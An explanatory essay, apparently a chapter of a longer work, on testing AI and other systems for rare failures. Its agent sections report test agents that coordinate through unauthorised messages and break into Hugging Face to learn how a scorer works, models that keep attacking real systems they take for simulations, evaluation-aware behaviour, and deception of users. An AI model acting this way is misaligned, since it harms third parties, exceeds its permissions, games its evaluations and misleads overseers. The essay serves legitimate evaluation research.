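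These results are good evidence that learned models can now forecast record heat well, but they don't contradict the storm experiment. The records are local, so a temperature that breaks London's July record may be normal in Baghdad, which is also in the training data. The models may therefore be succeeding through translocation. Sun and colleagues set a much harder test by removing strong storms from the entire tropics. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation, and they suggest more experiments that withhold extremes from training.

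The newer models' results on tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared in 2025. But the peak winds it predicted were still too weak, while the ECMWF ensemble's were closer to the reference data. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the learned models' storms remained about as weak as ERA5's even after developers trained the models further on newer ECMWF data. Historical data can therefore give a model inaccurate examples of some storms, as well as omitting others.

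### Making the missing storms

One proposed remedy is to build physical laws into learned models. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air nearest the ground, the inward force from pressure nearly balances the effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre. Models trained on all the data broke it about as badly as those trained without strong storms, yet predicted the storms' strength far better. Enforcing the balance might therefore make forecasts more realistic without helping models predict storms stronger than any in their training data.

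Hybrid systems, which combine learned and physics-based models, have had more success. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a test on the North China floods of July 2023. A regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall three days ahead when it took the surrounding weather from an American physics-based model, and 8.5 days ahead when it used Pangu-Weather, a learned model, instead. This division makes sense because the learned model handles large-scale weather, which is well represented in its training data, and the physics-based model works out the extreme rain. But this was a single flood, and other storms might not show such a large improvement.

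Developers can also add simulated extremes to the training data. A physics-based model can produce storms stronger than any on record wherever its equations still hold, because the laws of motion and heat are the same in a Category 5 storm as in a Category 1. Driving simulators have no comparable equations for what a frightened pedestrian will do. Even in weather models, developers have to approximate processes smaller than a grid box, such as individual clouds, and an approximation that works in ordinary weather may be wrong in an extreme storm.

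Zhang and colleagues consider this approach promising because FourCastNet did much better when its training data included strong storms. But those storms came from ERA5, so the comparison doesn't show that simulated storms would help as much. Sun and colleagues point out that researchers would also have to fit each artificial storm into a realistic global atmosphere.

Researchers can create such storms in several ways. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to calculate which small changes to the starting conditions would turn Fiona into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The altered storm followed a similar path to Sandy's, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa lower. Generative AI can produce many examples quickly, but they are harder to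 trust. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes a model that generates a thousand 66-hour weather sequences, all ending in the same chosen extreme, but warns that some may not be physically realistic.

Physics-based models need a lot of computing to produce extremes by chance. For an event that happens once in 1,000 years, researchers would need to simulate about 10,000 years to get ten examples. Rare-event sampling needs less computing. Researchers run many simulations at once, regularly estimate which are heading towards the extreme, stop the unpromising ones and make slightly altered copies of the rest. They keep track of the copying so they can still calculate how likely the extreme is.

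*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a learned model to make those estimates and steer a physics-based climate model towards severe heatwaves. The estimates only determine which simulations to continue, and the physics-based model calculates the weather. A bad estimate can therefore waste computing time or leave out some kinds of heatwave, but it can't produce a physically impossible heatwave.

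Sun and colleagues suggest adding extremes made this way to the training data. They could check whether this works by repeating their experiment with simulated Category 5 storms in place of the real ones they deleted, then testing the retrained model on the same 20 storms.

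## Language models in simulated wars and nuclear crises

Weather researchers could test their retrained models on real Category 5 storms, but nobody can run a similar test on a language model that advises a government in a nuclear crisis. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and there is no public record of a language model advising leaders who were close to one. Researchers therefore have to rely on war games, and they have no real outcomes to compare the results with.

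### How a language model plays a wargame

A wargame gives players a situation, some forces and a set of rules, and lets them see where their decisions lead. Governments have long used wargames to think about events that are too rare or dangerous to try out. To have a language model play, researchers write a prompt that describes its role, the state of the world and the available actions. The model replies with text that gives some reasoning and names one of the listed actions, such as launching a missile. A program then works out the consequences and adds them to the next prompt.

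*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. In each game, eight copies of the same model each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in total.

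Each action had a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally launched nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. But GPT-4 and Claude 2 played only 30 games each, so by the rule of three, either might still launch them in up to 10% of similar games. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions.

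Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The prompt also explains some of the escalation. When the researchers removed the nations' goals from the prompt, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions.

### A comparison with human experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same war game to language models and to 214 national-security experts, who played in 48 teams. Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and each team advises the US president in two rounds, with 21 possible actions in total across the two rounds. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, including their discussions, in 80 games per set-up.

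GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference. GPT-4 matched the experts in this sense on 10 actions, and GPT-4o, the newest of the three, on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon to pick targets.

The results depended partly on how the researchers set up the simulation. The models made more aggressive choices when they first wrote out a discussion between the players than when they gave a decision straight away. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but it tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. The simulated players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues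 call a "farcical harmony". The simulated patients in the medical chatbot study were also too much alike.

The experts' choices are the closest thing to a real baseline in any of these studies. But the experts were also playing a game, so even perfect agreement between them and the models would show only that the models play the game as experts do.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and itself once.

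The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but the program gave each option a number, and the side that chose the option with the higher number generally gained territory. A large enough lead won the game.

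Nine games had a limit of 40 turns but no deadline in the scenario. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
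| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in only one of its five games without a deadline, counting its game against itself, but in all eight games with one. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have called it cautious and expected it to stay that way.

Forecasts by GPT-5.2's opponents went wrong in the same way. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on major cities, and won. Its earlier moves had been a good guide to its behavior only while plenty of time was left in the game.

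### Was it the deadline?

The two sets of games differed in more than the deadline. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power. One deadline scenario warned of certain destruction unless the leader struck first, and another said that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

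GPT-5.2's opponents also differed between the open-ended and deadline games. Three of its four open-ended games against other models were against Claude, but five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini. Against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three deadline games. If three wins and three losses fell at random across those six games, all three wins would land in the deadline games one time in 20. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only six games and can't show whether the deadline or the higher stakes mattered more.

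The scenario that urges a first strike offers the closest like-for-like comparison. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in early rounds of this scenario that had no enforced deadline, and escalated sharply once there was one. But he doesn't list this scenario for any of the nine open-ended games, so it is unclear how many early rounds there were. A better test would run one scenario dozens of times with the same opponent, changing only the deadline.

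The results also depended on a rule that gave actions at nuclear levels a 5% to 15% chance of an "accident" that pushed them one to three steps higher. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament, but a model chose it only once, and that was Gemini. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, which would make the model look more extreme than it was.

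No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming." But the game rewarded escalation, which gave the models reason to avoid concessions. A player who conceded while the opponent pressed on would lose territory, and saving lives earned no reward. The models could see the territory change after each turn. Payne could check how much this mattered by rerunning the games with a reward for avoiding war.

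### From the game to a real crisis

Using these games to predict what would happen in a real crisis means assuming that the scenario resembles a real crisis, that the model treats it as real, that its outputs resemble the advice it would give in a real one, and that officials would act on that advice.

Like real crises, the scenarios include threats that may be bluffs, incomplete intelligence and accidents that the other side can mistake for attacks. But Payne's games have only two players and measure success by territory, and in Rivera and colleagues' games, actions take effect without delay. The more serious problem is that nobody knows what the correct rules would be. Known equations describe how a storm develops, but not how a leader would respond to a nuclear strike on a military base.

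The historical record also can't confirm or refute the results of Payne's games. He points out that we have only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, without a single use in a crisis between great powers. If each year were an independent trial, the rule of three would still allow an annual risk of nearly 4%. It is possible, as he suggests, that the taboo against using these weapons is weaker than it looks, because we can observe only crises that ended without their use.

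Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. When they told three of the models in a separate test that it was purely a simulation, average escalation didn't change significantly. This is limited evidence that models act the same way when they believe a crisis is real, because the nations in both versions had names like Purple and Orange, and the models may have treated both as fiction. In November 2026, the testing company Vals AI found that newer models responded differently to military scenes when testers described the scenes as a game, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*.

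Testers can't correct for this by assuming that a model will be more dangerous in reality than in a game, because some models behave worse when their reasoning treats a scene as fictional. *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports this behavior in Google's Gemini.

The premise about advice is doubtful for all three studies. Rivera and colleagues and Payne had the models act as national leaders, who had to pick an action, whereas an adviser might set out several options, explain the risks or ask for more information. Lamparth and colleagues' game was about advice, but they told the models to imitate a team of people rather than recommend what the models themselves judged best. A government would probably also give a model its own instructions and secret documents, and perhaps train it further. These changes could plausibly affect the model's choices,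 since writing out a discussion first changed the choices of the models studied.

None of the studies tested whether officials would follow the models' advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials who face too much information will come to rely on a model and carry out its proposals with little thought. Patriot crews relied on their system in a similar way in 2003, but users of the medical chatbots often didn't take up correct suggestions, so people don't always rely on the advice they get. Payne writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." He expects models to support human strategists, and to be used in combat decisions at lower levels first.

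This is the easiest of the four premises to study. Researchers could have officials play a wargame, give a randomly chosen half of them a model's advice, and compare the two groups' decisions, though the officials would still know that nobody could die.

### What the games can support

A single game is enough to show that a model can behave a certain way under certain conditions, even if the scenario is nothing like a real crisis. Payne's games show that GPT-5.2's restraint was not a fixed trait. If a developer had promised that the model would never recommend a nuclear strike, these games would disprove it.

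Researchers can also use games to compare models under identical conditions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) uses simulated conflicts to measure how often different models choose civilian targets. But a ranking may hold only for the conditions tested. In Payne's tournament, Claude had the best record in games without a deadline and the worst in games with one.

The games can't show how likely any outcome is in a real crisis. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of his 21 games (95%). That figure needs care even as a description of the games, because he counts every action numbered at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are threats. Running more games wouldn't make the percentage apply to real crises, because it depends on which scenarios he chose and how often he ran each one, and nobody knows how often such scenarios would arise in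 reality.

People who defend wargames often value them for turning up possibilities nobody had considered. Payne compares his work to that of Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, Cold War strategists who developed influential ideas about nuclear crises without a nuclear war to study. He argues models could play thousands of games and probe alliances for weaknesses at a fraction of the cost of human players. Lamparth and colleagues see the same appeal, but urge caution about using models in place of people.

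This argument is good but limited. A surprising result can be useful even without an estimate of how likely it is. GPT-5.2's results give any government considering a model as an adviser a reason to test it both with and without a deadline, a comparison that might not have occurred to anyone before.

Models may be worse than people at producing surprises in wargames. If a model makes much the same choices whether it plays pacifists or sociopaths, a thousand games could explore fewer possibilities than a few dozen games between real people who disagree. Computer players may also be surprising for the wrong reasons. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research on early American wargames, in which replacing people with computer models led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons. When a game produces an unexpected result, researchers can change one rule at a time to see whether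 it persists, then ask human experts to play the same scenario. If the result disappears when they remove a rule about accidents, for instance, they have learned about the game rather than the model.

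## Language-model agents in tests and in deployment

In the war games, a language model's choices had no effect outside the game. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, so its choices can have real effects. It receives a task and writes a command, such as to open a file or search the web. A program runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next command. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the agent finishes.

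### Imitating a workplace or a network

Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers set up to resemble a workplace or a network. In a coding test, the agent might get a copy of a software project and a description of a bug to fix. In a security test called capture the flag, testers build a network for a made-up company, hide secret text on one of its machines, and ask the agent to break in and find the text.

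Some tools, such as those that look things up in a company's records, are harder to imitate because they depend on systems outside the sandbox. Letting an untested model use the live systems could cause the harm that testers want to predict. One solution is to have a second language model make up each tool's output. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with records of about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used coding agents. They showed a language-model judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real.

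At first the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. The researchers then let the tool simulator consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services. This raised the rate to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. But the judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often with simulated tools as it had in the real sessions, which is better evidence that the simulation was realistic.

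### When the system can recognise a test

A language model can detect signs that a company is fictional or that a task is an exam, and may then act differently, whereas a weather model processes test and live observations the same way. This is the "different behaviour under test" error from the first section. Suppose an agent would break a rule in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and follows the rule in all of those. Testers will measure a rate of about 0.2%, however many tests they run.

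Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete sessions to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is scoring or overseeing the model.

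| Source of the sessions | Separate copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated replies to real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
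| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

The first column shows that a model asked to look for tests could easily recognise them, but not that GPT-5.2 recognised them while it was working. The second column misses any recognition that GPT-5.2 didn't write down. The separate copy often relied on simple clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users informally trying out the model.

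Evaluation awareness can also grow during training. It reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run described by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) announced their joint work. The 20.6% figure and the 26.8% for GPT-5.2 come from different models and tests, so they don't show a trend.

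### Does awareness change behaviour?

Although a model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Their post, which OpenAI also published, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 as examples. Williams and colleagues examined cases where GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested or reasoned about its overseers. Graders judged that this had affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. These judgments are weaker evidence than an experiment, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

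A better experiment would keep the task the same and change only how the model interprets it, as Rivera and colleagues tried to do in their war games. This change could improve or worsen the model's behavior, since Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it interpreted a scene as fiction.

Testers can't fix the problem by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test. The model may have recognised other tests without saying so. The remaining runs may also come mostly from milder scenarios that gave it less reason to be suspicious, which could make the corrected failure rate less accurate than the original.

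### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym, without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its customers. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access.

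OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let the three researchers, who come from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, even though it was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that they may have missed some errors in its analysis.

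Part of the motive for the attack came from the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Many agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they thought an automated scorer would check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the agents gained nothing.

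The agents don't seem to have mistaken Hugging Face for part of a simulation. In reasoning OpenAI has published, one noted that they were attacking a third party, which was "arguably unauthorized". A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues conclude that those who joined in realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but did so because they expected it to help the group.

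### What OpenAI had tested before

Neither account describes an earlier test of what thousands of agents would do if they were supposed to work alone but could communicate. OpenAI says it kept agents apart in most of its training and tests. In some of them, it let an agent delegate work to others through an official tool. It did not create a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym until after the attack.

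Testing agents one at a time can miss this kind of failure even if each test is perfectly realistic. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board. In a thousand separate tests, most likely no agent would start one, but among 30,000 agents there is a 95% chance that at least one will. Once a board exists, the agents are no longer independent. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

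OpenAI says in its technical report that the message board took the agents outside their normal training conditions. But agents had already started leaving messages during training in May, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded them for communicating in unauthorised ways.

OpenAI staff had also seen some of this before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. One team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In late June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed its security tests. As with Patriot, much of the evidence was available before anyone acted on it. By June, OpenAI could have placed a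 message board in a properly sealed network, given a large group of agents impossible tasks, and watched what they did.

OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. A developer who used the original test to predict how customers' agents behave might therefore greatly overestimate the danger. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without those protections, so the lower rate would not have applied to OpenAI's own tests.

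### Real systems taken for simulated ones

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own security tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all.

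The models were playing capture the flag. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. When the models came across real systems, they at first assumed these were part of the exercise.

The models reacted differently to growing evidence that the systems were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real company but continued its attack. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not there, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged. A newer research model concluded that its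 target was real and stopped, although it had already broken in.

Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models, but accepts that three isolated incidents can't establish one. The models were attacking different targets and had different evidence that those targets were real. The six runs in 141,006 also don't show how often Claude attacks real systems it comes across, because Anthropic doesn't say how often a model reached one and left it alone.

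These models treated real systems as a test and did things that would have been harmless in one. This is close to the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. More realistic tests could make models more likely to mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic points out that security tests commonly include realistic details, so a model can't be sure it is outside the exercise just because a target looks real.

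Anthropic describes more than a year of tests of what its models can do in a network, but it does not describe any earlier test of what they do when a supposedly simulated target turns out to be real. It also does not say whether it had tested many agents together. Testers could check how a model responds to a seemingly real target without risk by building a second fictional company outside the agreed target, filling it with signs that it is real, and seeing whether the model stops. A model might still work out that the second company is also fake, so passing this test would be weaker evidence than stopping at a real system. For now, Anthropic's own account is the main evidence about these incidents. The company said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR.

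### Tests made from real conversations

Building tests from real use can make them harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. Another language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they applied the same checks to its real conversations and compared the two rates.

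This method also brings the mix of test scenarios close to that of real use, without anyone having to invent them. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the observed rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The simulation also correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common for 12 of 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI's existing tests, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right for seven.

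The researchers also compared the simulation with a baseline that was harder to beat, the simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation did better in eight. This is encouraging because big changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

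The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. This removed any difference between old and new conversations, but most of the largest errors remained. They seem to have arisen mainly because the simulated software didn't match the real product. Without that mismatch, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers say they have since fixed what they believe was its main source.

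Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. But the researchers ran this search after the release, and calculator hacking is a single, fairly common problem. Rare problems are much harder to find, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

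### Forecasting from the worst results

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Two queries that have produced only safe answers so far may have elicitation probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a billion, but a test that records only pass or fail treats them the same.

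They estimate this probability by asking the same query many times or, when they are interested in one particular answer, by reading its probability directly from the model. Then they look at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as they include more queries. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. It is roughly the worst probability to expect among n queries. The forecast assumes that

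−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + k ln n,

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The left-hand side is a way of rescaling probabilities so that the line can continue upwards without ever predicting a probability above 1.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the relationship above is approximately a straight line when n is large.

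In an example with invented numbers, testers try 1,000 queries and find that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. For simplicity, the line goes through just these two points.

| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Measured |
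| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.021 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.054 | Forecast |

Q(n) is the probability that the worst of n queries gets a bad answer. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) falls by a quarter. The worst query in the test would almost always get a safe answer, but the worst of a million would get a bad one about 5% of the time.

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the second measurement had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.059, nearly three times as high.

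Jones and colleagues tested the method on several versions of Claude, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error across that range was about a factor of 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some of the others must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

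A forecast that is right to within a factor of ten can still be useful. An error that size hardly matters if the forecast is one in a billion, but if the forecast is 5%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. Small risks also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one.

The largest deployments in these experiments had 500,000 queries, while popular chatbots receive billions. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at that scale, but checking this would be extremely expensive.

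### When people use a model differently

Both methods assume that future queries will resemble past ones. Suppose a company gives its model a new tool, and one query in 1,000 is now of a kind that was impossible before. If the model answers half of these badly, it will give about 50 bad answers per 100,000 queries. The estimate from the line in the example would still be about 2% for the worst of those 100,000 queries. The old conversations would not contain these failures either, because none of them involved the tool.

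Williams and colleagues have some evidence on how much outdated data matters. They repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a fairly modest increase for conversations that old. But these were all ordinary chats, and the researchers caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in usage, but they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

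Developers can reduce the problem by using the most recent conversations and updating their forecasts after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real time, as a warning that a model is getting close to some bad behaviour. That could catch a gradual change, but OpenAI's agents went from the first message on the rebuilt board to breaking into Hugging Face in about three days. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but in July that system was not running on the tests involved.

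## Searching a simulator for the failures it contains

Jones and colleagues forecast rare chatbot failures by extrapolating from an ordinary sample of queries. Engineers with a simulator can look for failures more directly, by steering the simulated traffic, weather or pilots towards whatever makes the system fail. This finds failures that random runs would almost never produce, but only if the simulator can produce them.

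Engineers have used the approach on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. Large passenger and cargo aircraft in many countries must carry such a system, and most have an older one called TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, issue instructions to climb, descend or hold a certain rate of climb or descent. The developers of ACAS X had a computer calculate the best advice for each situation from a mathematical model of how aircraft move, rather than training a neural network on past flights.

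In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe testing prototypes of ACAS X for the Federal Aviation Administration. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### Playing against the pilots

The simulator contained two aircraft, each with its own sensors, pilot and copy of ACAS X. Until ACAS X gave an instruction, the pilots turned, climbed and changed speed at random, following a statistical model of American air traffic built from a large body of radar data.

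Lee and colleagues call these random inputs disturbances. An ordinary simulation picks them with a random number generator, while adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to search for ones that bring the aircraft closer together.

An opponent with complete freedom would win too easily, for example by making one aircraft dive into the other at the last second, which no warning system could prevent and hardly any pilot would do. The algorithm therefore loses points for unlikely moves. Its reward R depends on what has happened in the run.

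| Point in the run | Reward, R |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a near collision | R_E, a fixed bonus |
| The run ends without one | −d, where d is the aircraft's distance at their closest |
| Any earlier step | log p(x \| s) |

Here s is the current state of the simulation, x is the disturbance the algorithm picks, and p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in that state under the traffic model. The −d term helps before the algorithm has found any near collision, because it ranks misses by how close they were. If the bonus is large enough, the algorithm will first find a near collision and then look for a more likely way to reach one.

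Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward reflects how likely the whole sequence is. Suppose one path to a near collision needs two moves, each with a probability of one in 100, and another needs a single move with a probability of one in 100,000. The paths score −9.2 and −11.5 in natural logarithms before the bonus, so the algorithm favors the first.

The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used to play board games. It stores its runs as a tree that branches wherever they diverge. On each new run, it mostly follows branches that have led to high rewards, sometimes tries less explored ones, and finishes with random moves. After 2,000 runs from one starting position, it returns the path with the highest total reward. This is the most likely path to failure it has found, though a more likely one may exist.

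The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal memory, so Lee and colleagues couldn't save the state of a simulation and return to it. They had the search algorithm choose the simulator's random seeds. The same seeds always give the same run, so the algorithm can return to any earlier point by replaying them. The search doesn't require knowing how the system works inside, so engineers could test a neural network the same way.

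### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions drawn from the traffic model and found near collisions from 18 of them. In one, ACAS X issued an instruction to climb. The simulated pilot took five seconds to respond, and by then the two aircraft had crossed in altitude, so the pilot began climbing towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot took another three seconds to react, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. They had also been turning towards each other, which left less time to avoid a collision.

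The climb would have been sensible if the pilot had started it at once. The failure came from the advice, the pilot's delay and the timing of the crossing together, a combination that an engineer writing test cases by hand might not have thought of.

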